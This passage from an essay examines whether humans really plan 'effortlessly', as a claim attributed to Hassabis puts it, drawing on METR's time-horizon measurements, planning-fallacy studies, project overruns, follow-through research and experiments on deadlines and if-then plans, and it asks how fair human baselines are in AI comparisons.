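A change in test conditions can change the human baseline a lot, even when the people stay the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about pictures. In one condition, people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards. In another, they read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked. The online participants got 67 per cent right after a glimpse and 81 per cent with unlimited time. Of 20 AI models that answered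 the same questions, 13 did better than people who had a glimpse, but only six did better than people with unlimited time.

The unhurried condition is the fairer comparison, because it is closer to how the models receive the task. But people can do better than they did in that condition. For one set of pictures containing tiny details, an earlier publication reported human accuracy of almost 99 per cent, while people in Kang and colleagues' best condition got 61 per cent. Kang and colleagues suggest that some of the details may have been too small to see on a screen that didn't allow zooming. If so, many of these mistakes were due more to the display than to people's ability.

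Readers usually lack the information to make such allowances. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit.

A human baseline will also be too low if the participants had little reason to try. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot study with rewards for correct answers and one without. Average accuracy was higher with rewards in 19 of 27 combinations of mathematics questions, AI models and ways of answering. If rewards made no difference, we would expect about half. The paper describes the improvement as small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems, asks developers to state how long the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also say how they motivated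 participants and how much time a typical question actually took.

### METR's timed software tasks

The most informative example comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) expressed a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs for it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

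METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. METR generally took a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which very long times affect less than they affect an ordinary average. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

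The next step is to fit a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. METR uses a logistic curve, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. h and β describe whoever is attempting the tasks, and METR chooses the values that best fit their successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the task length at which someone succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, with a smaller β giving a slower decline. If the horizon is an hour and a half and β is 1, the chance of success is one in three on a three-hour task and one in five on a six-hour task.

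METR designed the method for AI systems, but Kwa and colleagues also applied it to their own experts. They had paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, so they expected a time horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about an hour and a half.

Kwa and colleagues think this success rate is artificially low, which weakens what would otherwise be striking support for the shortfall argument. Experienced professionals failed half the time at self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which their successful colleagues finished in ninety minutes. But Kwa and colleagues were collecting successful attempts to time, not measuring how often people succeed. They paid bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than other people, so a contractor who saw that a task would take all day could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to something easier. Other people lacked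 the expertise a task required, or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or bored.

A contractor who drops a five-hour task after twenty minutes because other work pays better has failed the task, but has hardly shown an inability to plan, and the choice may even reflect planning. Missing expertise, however, is a real limitation, and so is boredom if the question is how reliably people finish what they start. Kwa and colleagues didn't measure how many of the failures had each cause, so we can't correct the figure. It measures how these people performed under this pay scheme and is only weak evidence of what they were able to do.

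The length of a task also depends on whose time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues took some real problems from one of their own software projects and gave them to its maintainers and to outside contractors. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. On the problems both groups attempted, the maintainers were five to 18 times faster, mainly because they already knew the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

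Leaving out failures also distorts the measurements. If three people attempt a task, one finishes in four hours and two give up after six, METR counts it as a four-hour task. According to a note on the method's limits published by METR (2026), the measured lengths would be greater if a failure after six hours were treated as a sign that the task takes more than six. Kwa and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

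### From sixteen hours to a month

A post on LessWrong, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, makes more of the human data than METR does. People often ask when AI systems will succeed half the time, or four times in five, at tasks that take a month. The post's objection is that nobody has shown that people can do this. It proposes comparing machines with the success rate that people actually achieved at each length, even if the data are poor. (On METR's data, GPT-5 already had a longer 50% horizon than the human experts.)

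METR's curve for its experts gives them about a 22 per cent chance of success at a 16-hour task. Together with the horizon of an hour and a half, this gives a β of a little over one half, so human success falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer. The post then extends the curve to month-long tasks, where the chance of success is about 3 per cent. This raises the question, included in the post, of why a machine should have to succeed half the time to count as human-level when people would almost always fail.

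This is a fair challenge to an arbitrary threshold, but 3 per cent is almost useless as an estimate of how often people complete month-long projects. One of several reasons is that the figure fits a month of 720 hours, counted day and night. Kwa and colleagues count a month's work as 167 hours, and the same curve gives about 7 per cent for a task of that length.

The contractors also never had a month to work on a task. METR paid them for at most eight hours per task, so anyone facing a 16-hour task had to finish it in half the usual time or carry on unpaid. Even the 22 per cent success rate at 16 hours comes from the fitted curve, not from a count of successes. The post acknowledges the incentive problem and tries two other success rates at 16 hours, 50 and 80 per cent, while keeping the starting point of the curve fixed. Extending those curves to 167 hours gives about 30 and 73 per cent.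 The predicted success rate for a month's work therefore ranges from 7 to 73 per cent, depending on how hard we think the contractors would have tried for better pay.

A month's work might consist of many routine steps, which most professionals could get through, or of proving a difficult theorem, which most could not. We can't tell from METR's tasks which kind lies further along the curve, because they stop at 30 hours. The post makes this point, which weakens the 3 per cent figure as much as it weakens METR's own forecasts. According to METR's website, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

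According to METR's note, most month-long tasks also require people to work together, while every task in METR's collection is self-contained. None involves asking a manager for advice, so the data can't show how people would perform with normal feedback. The curve has only two adjustable quantities, so it can't fit the easy and difficult tasks separately. Results on tasks of a few minutes therefore affect its predictions for month-long tasks.

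So METR's figures can't support the second premise of the shortfall argument where it concerns long-term planning. They do show that professionals often fail to finish a day's work when they are free to abandon it. To learn about plans that last for months, we need to study people who have made such plans.

### Inflated people and careless people

METR's figure may make people look worse than they are, but casual comparisons more often make them look better. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the error of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Buckner says it combines two mistakes. One is to insist that a capacity take its human form, for example by denying that bats have mental maps because they find their way by echo rather than by sight. The other is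 to confabulate, which means to sincerely give an inaccurate account of our own thinking. We imagine that we reason calmly from the facts and know our own motives, although decades of psychology experiments suggest otherwise.

Buckner cites research on apes in which experimenters compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger through a plastic screen. Experimenters have also tested the children with members of their own species and with familiar objects, but the chimpanzees with neither. When the children did better, it was easy to attribute the result to their mental abilities and overlook these differences in testing conditions.

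A similar mistake can affect comparisons with machines. Critics complained that neural networks needed millions of examples to learn what a person learns from one. Buckner replies that a child who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and that the brain replays experiences during sleep. He estimates that those ten minutes could amount to tens of thousands of examples. The estimate is rough, based on how fast people see and how memory works, and it doesn't prove that people and networks learn equally efficiently. But it does show that the critics hadn't checked their assumption that people learn from one example.

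Hassabis's remark about effortless planning may be anthropofabulation too, because he describes how planning feels to someone whose plans worked out. That suspicion is a reason to measure how well people plan, and the measurements may show that they plan as well as he thinks.

The opposite error is to treat careless participants as the human standard. If an online worker clicks through a hundred questions without reading them, the answers will be close to chance, and almost any system will seem better than humans by comparison. *GAIN* (2026), a test about when to follow or depart from a rule at work, collected 8,400 decisions from people who had held jobs. It included dummy questions that told workers which option to choose, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. Kang and colleagues used eight attention checks and kept only participants who failed no more than two.

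Such screening is sensible, but it changes what the baseline measures. Removing inattentive participants shifts the scores away from performance and towards competence. The resulting baseline is right for asking whether people are *able* to plan or to understand a hint, but wrong for judging Hassabis's demand for consistency, because lapses of attention are a large part of what makes people inconsistent. Researchers who want to measure how often people slip have to keep the slips in the data. They should also study people who have a reason to care about the outcome, since a worker who rushes through a survey for a small fee may be very careful with her own savings.

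## Long-term planning: how far ahead people plan and how often they follow through

Hassabis says people plan degrees and careers "quite effortlessly". Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as planning, because planning involves several tasks and a person may be good at only some of them.

A student considering a year-long bookkeeping course has to *look ahead*, which means working through possible actions and their consequences. If she takes the Tuesday class, her sister must collect the children, and if her sister moves away in spring, somebody else must. She also has to *forecast* how long the coursework will take and what it will cost her. Once she enrols, she has to *follow through* for a year and *revise* her plan when something changes, such as a child falling ill. A person can do one of these well and another badly. Someone might foresee every step but expect each to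 take half as long as it does, or forecast the work accurately but never do it.

Researchers have mostly studied these four skills separately, in different people and over periods from a few seconds to several years. We therefore can't combine their findings into a success rate for a typical planner, but we can ask which skills people lack.

### Looking ahead

The number of possible plans grows quickly with each added step. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred possible two-step plans and a million six-step plans. Nobody can examine them all, so planners have to limit how far ahead they look and ignore most of the possibilities.

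*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied how far ahead people plan using a variant of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions, so a player can always think further ahead.

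Planning can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred its depth from players' moves. They wrote a program that judges a position quickly by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line. It then looks ahead, extending the most promising line of play and dropping poor ones. Like a person, it sometimes overlooks a pattern. For each of 40 people who played one another, the researchers found the settings that best reproduced that person's moves. With those settings, the program correctly predicted about 41 per cent of the moves held back for testing, on a board with up to 36 squares to choose from. In a separate test, 30 people who knew the game could tell the program's play from human play only 55 per cent of the time.

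A person's planning depth is the length of the best line of play the program finds with that person's settings. Players typically had a depth of four to six moves, counting the opponent's replies, so someone with a depth of six is thinking about three moves of her own.

Thirty people played five sessions each, and with practice they planned further ahead, by about a quarter of a move per session. They also improved enough that they would win about five games in eight against their earlier selves. Deeper planning accounted for roughly two-fifths of the improvement and fewer oversights for about half. The same two changes appeared in 1,000 people who had played at least a hundred games on a phone app in their own time.

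The estimate of four to six moves is probably somewhat high, since it exceeds what the players themselves reported and what some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the program makes a concrete plan for only the first few moves and a looser one for the rest. The program also stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people stop more strategically. When the researchers gave it a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth fell.

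Thinking further ahead doesn't always help. In one experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

Other psychologists have observed how people plan by hiding the information they need and tracking what they uncover. In their task, a player moves a spider across a web in three steps and gains or loses points at each stop. The amounts stay hidden until the player clicks on a stop, and each click adds a three-second wait, so players must weigh information against time. On average, players scored about one point per round less than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made, and about five points more than random clicking would have earned. They tended to stop clicking when one route looked clearly better than the next best. When the largest gains and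 losses were at the ends of the routes, many players checked the ends first and worked backwards.

People look a short way ahead, but they are fairly good at judging where to look and when to stop. Always searching further would waste effort on a problem like this one.

These games have fixed rules and last only minutes, unlike a bookkeeping course. Wei Ji Ma, one of the board game researchers, says in a Medical Xpress report (2023) that it is crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life. The number of moves people plan ahead in a game is also a poor guide to how many months ahead they can plan, because they can choose the size of their steps. "Take the course, pass the exam, apply for the job" has only three steps but may take two years. Someone who can plan only a few steps ahead could still plan a career, though not in much detail.

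### Forecasting when a task will be finished

People are much worse at predicting when they will finish. Kahneman and Tversky named this error the *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published in a journal in 1979). They noted that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but they said the error often occurs even when the forecaster is penalized for it.

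They thought people make the error because they forecast from the details of the project at hand (an "internal" approach) rather than from how long similar projects have taken (an "external" approach). The internal approach goes wrong because a project can be late in many ways, each of them unlikely. A building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. If there are ten such independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The builder therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of finishing late, even if he is right that each danger is unlikely.

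Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were writing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked them to predict as accurately as they could when they would hand it in. The interviewer also asked when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived, so the result doesn't depend on the students' memories.

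On average, the students predicted that they would need 33.9 more days, and they took 55.5. Even these averages are flattering, because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the records closed, two semesters after the survey. How well the students did depends on the threshold:

| What counts as success | Average forecast | Students who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing by the date for everything going well | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 (11%) |
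| Finishing by the date they thought most accurate | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| Finishing by the date for everything going badly | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 (49%) |
| Finishing before the records closed | none | 33 of 37 (89%) |

The 30 per cent figure can be cited as evidence that people can't plan, and the 89 per cent figure as evidence that they can, though both describe the same students writing the same theses. The 49 per cent figure is more surprising, because about half the students finished later than they had predicted even after imagining everything going as badly as possible.

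The students' forecasts were too early on average, but they had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who predicted a later date generally did finish later. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have added three weeks to every forecast and been about right on average for the students who finished.

The telephone survey also came late in the project, when the theses were nearly complete. The error is more striking for that reason, since the students had little work left to estimate. But the 89 per cent is also weaker evidence of long-term planning, because the survey missed anyone who had given up in the autumn and the remaining students were predicting only about a month ahead.

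Buehler and colleagues found the same bias in everyday tasks. They asked about a hundred students to name one academic task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within the week. Among the tasks the students finished, the academic ones took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the others took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been about 70 to 75 per cent sure of meeting their predictions, but met only 37 per cent of the academic ones and 43 per cent of the others. The bias was just as large among students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

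In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while making a prediction. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 per cent about what might go wrong and 7 per cent about past projects. They had plenty of past experience to draw on. In a classroom survey, students reported finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than they had expected.

People don't seem to correct for this pattern even when they're aware of it. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 people in two studies how early or late they usually finished compared with their own predictions. On average they said slightly late, but this awareness didn't make their next predictions less optimistic.

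There is some evidence that people can take the external view of their own work but seldom do so unless something prompts them. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to forecast when somebody else would finish, the forecasts were too late and relied more on the other person's record. People's optimism about their own work also disappeared when the researchers had them connect their past experience with the current task.

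The planning fallacy affects people's estimates of when they will finish a task more than their estimates of how many hours it will take, a distinction that Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) draw in *Backward planning*. The finish date is harder to predict because it also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination. A student may correctly estimate that an essay needs ten hours of work but overestimate how much free time she will have before Friday.

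### Large projects

Organisations with professional estimators seem to forecast no better than individuals. The best-known evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades collecting data on large projects. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), his colleague Alexander Budzier reports that about half of the projects kept to their budgets, 8 per cent kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. As with the theses, the success rate depends heavily on the threshold, and the famous 0.5 per cent counts only projects that met all three targets.

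*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compared the final cost of 11,011 projects, excluding inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Just over half went over budget. The average overrun was 1 per cent for solar power, 15 per cent for roads, 39 per cent for rail, 120 per cent for nuclear power stations and 157 per cent for the Olympic Games. The paper attributes much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical units, while a nuclear power station is usually designed for its site. We would expect roughly this pattern if people forecast well when they have done the same thing many times and badly when they think they are facing something unique.

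Computing projects overran their budgets by 73 per cent on average, but a few extreme overruns raised that figure. Only 18 per cent of the projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, so the typical overrun was far smaller than the average.

Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, disputes the general picture using data on all 138 major road schemes that England's national roads agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme went 2.4 per cent over budget, and 42 per cent of schemes cost no more than planned. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme came in 6 per cent under budget. Chapman also cites a complaint that other researchers can't check Flyvbjerg's data because they don't appear to be openly available. The English figures are public and include every completed scheme, so they weren't selected for good or bad results, but they cover only road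 schemes by one experienced agency.

Results from Scandinavia are similar for cost and worse for time. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) covers 111 Norwegian projects, which on average cost 5 per cent less than parliament had budgeted but finished ten months late. Only about a third met both targets. Of 41 Danish projects described in *Public Civil Engineering Projects* (Koch and Frederiksen, 2025), 18 per cent exceeded their budgets and 60 per cent were delayed. Budgets are easier to keep than dates, perhaps because a government can set aside a reserve of money and leave it unspent.

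These findings reveal less about human planning than the headlines suggest. A railway is the work of thousands of people, and its supporters may deliberately understate its cost to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues point out. An official who does this has forecast the cost fairly well but hasn't disclosed the forecast. The 37 thesis students had no such motive, so their errors are better evidence about forecasting, although the sample is small.

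### Following through

People can forecast when they will finish a task and then not finish it, or never start. Psychologists call this difference between what people intend to do and what they do the *intention-action gap*, or the intention-behaviour gap.

In 2013 Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn pooled ten studies of physical exercise, with nearly 4,000 participants. Of those who intended to exercise, 46 per cent didn't follow through. Almost nobody exercised without intending to. An intention therefore seems to be close to necessary for regular exercise, but to lead to it only about half the time.

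But people who form intentions may differ from those who don't in other ways, such as their health. In 2006, to isolate the effect of intentions, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had successfully strengthened some participants' intentions and then measured their behaviour. Strengthening intentions did change behaviour, but only about half as much as it changed the intentions themselves, which rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), compared with about one-third for behaviour.

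Studies of New Year's resolutions have measured follow-through over longer periods. In the 1980s John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 Americans who had made a resolution. After a week, 77 per cent said they were keeping it, and after two years, 19 per cent said so. In a Swedish study of 1,066 people, which Martin Oscarsson and colleagues published in 2020, 55 per cent of those who answered a year later considered themselves successful.

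People who resolve to make a change evidently succeed far more often than people who only want to. In 2002 Norcross and two colleagues compared 159 people who had made a resolution with 123 who wanted to make a similar change but hadn't resolved to. Six months later, 46 per cent of the resolvers reported continuous success, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The resolvers may have been more motivated from the start, so the resolution itself doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

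All three studies of resolutions relied on self-reports. Someone who has given up may avoid the follow-up call, and someone who has gone running twice since January may report success. People also choose their own resolutions, so "I will eat better" and "I will stop smoking" count equally. These problems probably make people look more reliable than they are, though we don't know by how much.

In a 2006 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analyzed the attendance records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract costing over $70 went about 4.3 times a month and paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They had apparently chosen the contract based on how often they intended to go. They failed both to follow through and to predict that they wouldn't, since a member who knew she would go once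 a week would have bought the pass.

Exercise and diet plans are hard to follow through on because they require the same small effort repeatedly and indefinitely. People do better with tasks that can be completed. In the study of everyday tasks by Buehler and colleagues, almost half of the tasks that students meant to finish within a week were still unfinished when it ended. But by the end of the semester, the students said they had finished 91 of 97 academic tasks and 62 of 78 other tasks.

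Hassabis's own example, the four-year degree, is a much longer task. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported in 2019 that 39 per cent of full-time students who began a bachelor's degree finished it in the intended time, and 67 per cent had finished after three more years. In the United States, the Department of Education found that 64 per cent of full-time students who first entered a four-year college in 2014 had graduated from it within six years. The 64 per cent does not include students who transferred and graduated from another college.

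As with the theses, a minority of students finish their degrees on time, but a clear majority eventually finish. These figures are better evidence about long-term planning than any of the studies of resolutions, because they cover years, include whole national cohorts and don't depend on memory. They also contradict Hassabis's "we all", since about a third of the students who start a degree don't complete it within several extra years, and many adults never start one. His "effortlessly" is also wrong, because finishing a degree takes effort.

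The figures also contradict his critics. Most people who start a degree finish it, so critics can't use degrees to show that most people are incapable of pursuing a goal for several years. However, students are a selected group, and colleges keep them going with timetables and deadlines, which limits what we can infer about people in general and about people working alone.

### Revising the plan

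Completion figures count everyone who leaves a course as a failure. Suppose the bookkeeping student, who wanted a better job, drops out in February because her employer has offered to train her in payroll, which pays better. Leaving gets her a better job sooner, so staying until June would have been worse planning.

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people make plans when they could simply decide what to do at each moment. He answers that we have limited time to think, and that we need to coordinate with other people and with our future selves. If a student decides in August to attend class on Tuesdays, she doesn't have to decide again every week, and her sister can schedule work around the class.

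On Bratman's account, plans are typically *partial*. The student decides to take the course but leaves open how she will get there and when she will revise for the exam. She fills in these details as the time approaches and she knows more. The plan still constrains her, because she has to find some way of getting to class and can't consistently accept a regular Tuesday shift. The gaps are not a defect, since settling every detail in August would waste effort on details that will probably change by October. The board-game players did something similar when they planned the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely, although a philosopher's account of good planning and a program's estimate of planning depth are very different kinds of evidence.

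Plans also need some stability. If the student reconsidered every Tuesday evening whether to take the course, she would lose the benefit of having decided. But she shouldn't keep to the plan whatever happens. Bratman thinks a reasonable planner has habits that determine when to reconsider, such as ignoring a wet evening but taking a job offer into account. To judge whether someone planned badly, we need to know what she learned after making the plan as well as whether she followed it.

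This changes how we should read some of the figures for large projects. According to Koch and Frederiksen, most of the Danish delays came from changes to what the builders had to deliver. Some of those changes may have corrected bad plans and others improved good ones. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late and at many times its original cost, and is now one of the world's most recognisable buildings. The Project Management Institute contrasts it with an accounting system on which a German supermarket company spent half a billion euros. The system went live on time and won industry awards, but fifteen months later a new chief executive scrapped it because it didn't fit the business. The company had followed its plan faithfully but would have done better to revise it.

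If every abandoned project counts as a "revised plan", nobody ever fails. A useful test is whether the person changed plans because of something she learned, and whether the new plan serves the same aim or one she has reason to prefer. The student who takes the payroll training passes this test, but the one who skipped three Tuesdays to watch television and then said bookkeeping wasn't for her probably doesn't. Few surveys include enough questions to distinguish these cases, so the share of dropouts who planned well is unknown.

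The limited evidence on revising plans suggests that people also make the opposite mistake and persist too long. In a study published in 2021, the economist Steven Levitt invited undecided people to toss a virtual coin on a website. Many faced serious decisions, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship. People whose coin told them to make the change were more likely to make it. Six months later, those facing important decisions were happier, on average, than people whose coin had told them to leave things as they were. Because the coin toss was random, differences in character can't easily explain the result. But the participants were volunteers who were already undecided, they reported their own happiness, and some stopped answering. The study is still a reason to doubt that sticking to a plan is always better than abandoning it.

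### Which of the four skills is weak

Forecasting is the clearest weakness in how people plan. They usually expect to finish earlier than they do, and experience doesn't correct this. In all three studies by Buehler and colleagues described here, a majority missed the date they had predicted. A definition of general intelligence that required people to predict accurately when they will finish would exclude most of the students, so it fails under the shortfall argument.

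People abandon about half of their intentions to exercise, but they complete most of the degrees they begin. This uneven record is a reason not to require that a general intelligence carry out nearly everything it intends, or do so on schedule. The ability to pursue some goal for several years could still be a requirement, because so many people have done that, at least with a college's support.

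The second premise lacks support for both looking ahead and revising plans. People look only a few moves ahead in a game, but they choose those moves sensibly, and nobody has shown that planning a year requires looking further ahead. Researchers have hardly measured how well people revise their plans.

The evidence also covers only part of Hassabis's ten-year example, because a graduation record shows only that the student finished the degree. Some graduates had a better job in mind from the start and others chose the subject because a friend did, but the record is the same for both. To find out how many people carry out ten-year plans, researchers would have to ask people for their plans and check ten years later whether they had followed them.

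## Tools, deadlines and institutions: whose ability is it?

Most people who start a degree finish it, but with a college's support. A degree may therefore show what the graduate can do alone, or only what the graduate and the college can do together. If hardly anyone could finish a project lasting several years alone, a definition of general intelligence that required *unaided* long-term planning would exclude nearly everybody, and the shortfall argument would refute it.

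To find out how much a support contributes, researchers can give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the results.

### Deadlines

In the first of two experiments in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002), 99 professionals on a semester-long course had to write three short papers. One class had to hand in a paper at the end of each third of the course. The other class chose their own deadlines in advance and lost 1 per cent of the grade for each day they were late. Only 27 per cent chose the last day for all three papers, which was the sensible choice for someone with perfect self-control because she could still finish early.

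The class with imposed deadlines got slightly better grades on the papers (88.8 against 85.7) and much better grades on a final project (86 against 77). Students who spaced their own deadlines evenly did nearly as well as the class with imposed deadlines. But the researchers assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so some other difference between the classes could explain the result.

In the second experiment, 60 students were individually assigned to one of three groups: one had a deadline every week, one chose its own deadlines, and one had only a final deadline. Each student had three weeks to proofread three texts of meaningless academic prose and was paid 10 cents per error found, minus a dollar for each day late. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. People seemed to know that they procrastinate, but to be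 worse at preventing it than an outsider who set their deadlines would be.

This result was well known for two decades, but it has not held up. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated the proofreading experiment at a large American public university and found that deadlines had a negligible effect on every measure of performance. A 2024 draft of the replication, which had 120 participants, reports that the type of deadline accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in how many errors participants found in the original experiment, but less than half of one per cent in the new one.

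The draft also describes oddities in the original data. All 60 of the original students submitted all three texts, whereas only 54 of the 120 new participants did. In the new data, people who found many errors in one text tended to find many in the others, with correlations of at least 0.82 between texts. In the original data, they ranged from −0.21 to 0.48. The draft calls this a lack of robustness. The new experiment also differed from the original in that participants worked on a computer and earned twice as much per error.

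Fifty-one participants gave up without submitting the first text, although they could have collected another five dollars by submitting all three blank, with about thirty clicks.

*Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014) also found that many students set themselves binding deadlines, but those who did completed no more tasks than those who didn't. The students were overconfident about how much they would complete. In the replication, 37 of the 40 people who could set early deadlines for the first two texts did so, so people evidently want this kind of support even when it doesn't measurably help them.

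All the proofreading groups had a final deadline, because everyone faced penalties after three weeks. The experiments therefore show that intermediate deadlines add little to a final one, but they don't show what would happen to a student whose college never asked for the essay.

### If-then plans

People can also support themselves with an *implementation intention*, a plan that ties an action to a cue. The bookkeeping student might decide, "When the children are in bed on Wednesday, I will open my notes and do three exercises." Psychologists think such a plan makes her quicker to notice the moment and start work.

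In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average effect on goal achievement of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between the averages of people with and without a plan, divided by the standard deviation. If the results follow bell curves, this means the average person with an if-then plan does better than about 74 per cent of people without one.

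Later estimates are smaller. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the effect on behaviour was the smallest, at 0.27, and the overall average was 0.36. One correction for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments reduced that average to 0.15. An effect of that size means the average planner does better than about 56 per cent of non-planners, compared with 50 per cent if planning had no effect.

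The benefit also varies with the task. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, where 92 per cent of those who planned how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69 per cent of the rest. Before a 2008 American primary election, researchers had callers ask voters when they would go to vote and where they would be coming from. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among the people they tried to call and 42.9 per cent among those they didn't.

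Both of those are single actions, while a year-long course requires the same effort every week. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018), some of 877 gym members chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. This made no difference to how often they went, although most members believed that planning helps. It may not have been a fair test of if-then plans, because "Thursday at six" doesn't name a cue that a person will notice. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) excluded plans of that kind. In the remaining trials, which lasted from one week to two years, people with if-then plans reported eating about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day than people whom researchers had only encouraged to eat more.

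If-then plans may help most where self-control is weakest. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31, with larger effects in younger children. Such plans might also help adults more on days when their self-control is weak, but these averages can't be used to check this.

### The record of similar projects

Deadlines and if-then plans are meant to change what people do, while Kahneman's remedy for the planning fallacy corrects their expectations, the weakest part of human planning. Forecasters collect the records of similar past projects, see how the results were distributed, and then judge where the new project is likely to fall. In practice, they often simply add a standard percentage to every estimate instead.

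Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012), in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, point out two weaknesses of the short cut. The right percentage for one kind of bridge may be wrong for another, and builders who know about the addition can lower their quotes to offset it. Suppose a bridge will cost £100 million and an optimistic builder honestly estimates £80 million. Adding 25 per cent gives the right answer. But if the builder expects the addition and quotes £64 million to win the work, adding 25 per cent gives only £80 million.

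The paper also covers about 4,000 projects from two sources. Practically every project in one set went over budget, but the other set had little or no overrun, so a standard addition would have made its forecasts worse. The method depends on choosing a good comparison, and the paper doesn't test how much it improves forecasts. The best evidence that it can help is still the experiment by Buehler and colleagues in which students supplied their own past record and the researchers only prompted them to use it.

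### A package of supports over three years

These experiments mostly lasted days or weeks. The City University of New York has tested a programme for community college students that comes closer to Hassabis's four-year degree. Susan Scrivener and colleagues reported in 2015 on 896 low-income students, some of whom received places in the programme at random. Those students had to study full time, and they got close advising, tutoring, free textbooks, free travel and help with tuition fees. After three years, 40 per cent of them had a degree, compared with 22 per cent of the others. After six years the gap had shrunk to about ten percentage points, because many of the others had finished later.

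So supports can matter a great deal, at least when several are provided together and kept up over time. Some of the effect probably came from money rather than planning, since a student who drops out because she can't afford the bus has not planned badly. The students outside the programme also had an ordinary college's timetable and examinations, so the trial measures the effect of adding support, not how people would do with none.

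### Is the notebook part of the mind?

All these comparisons treat the support as something outside the person. Some philosophers think that this draws the line in the wrong place.

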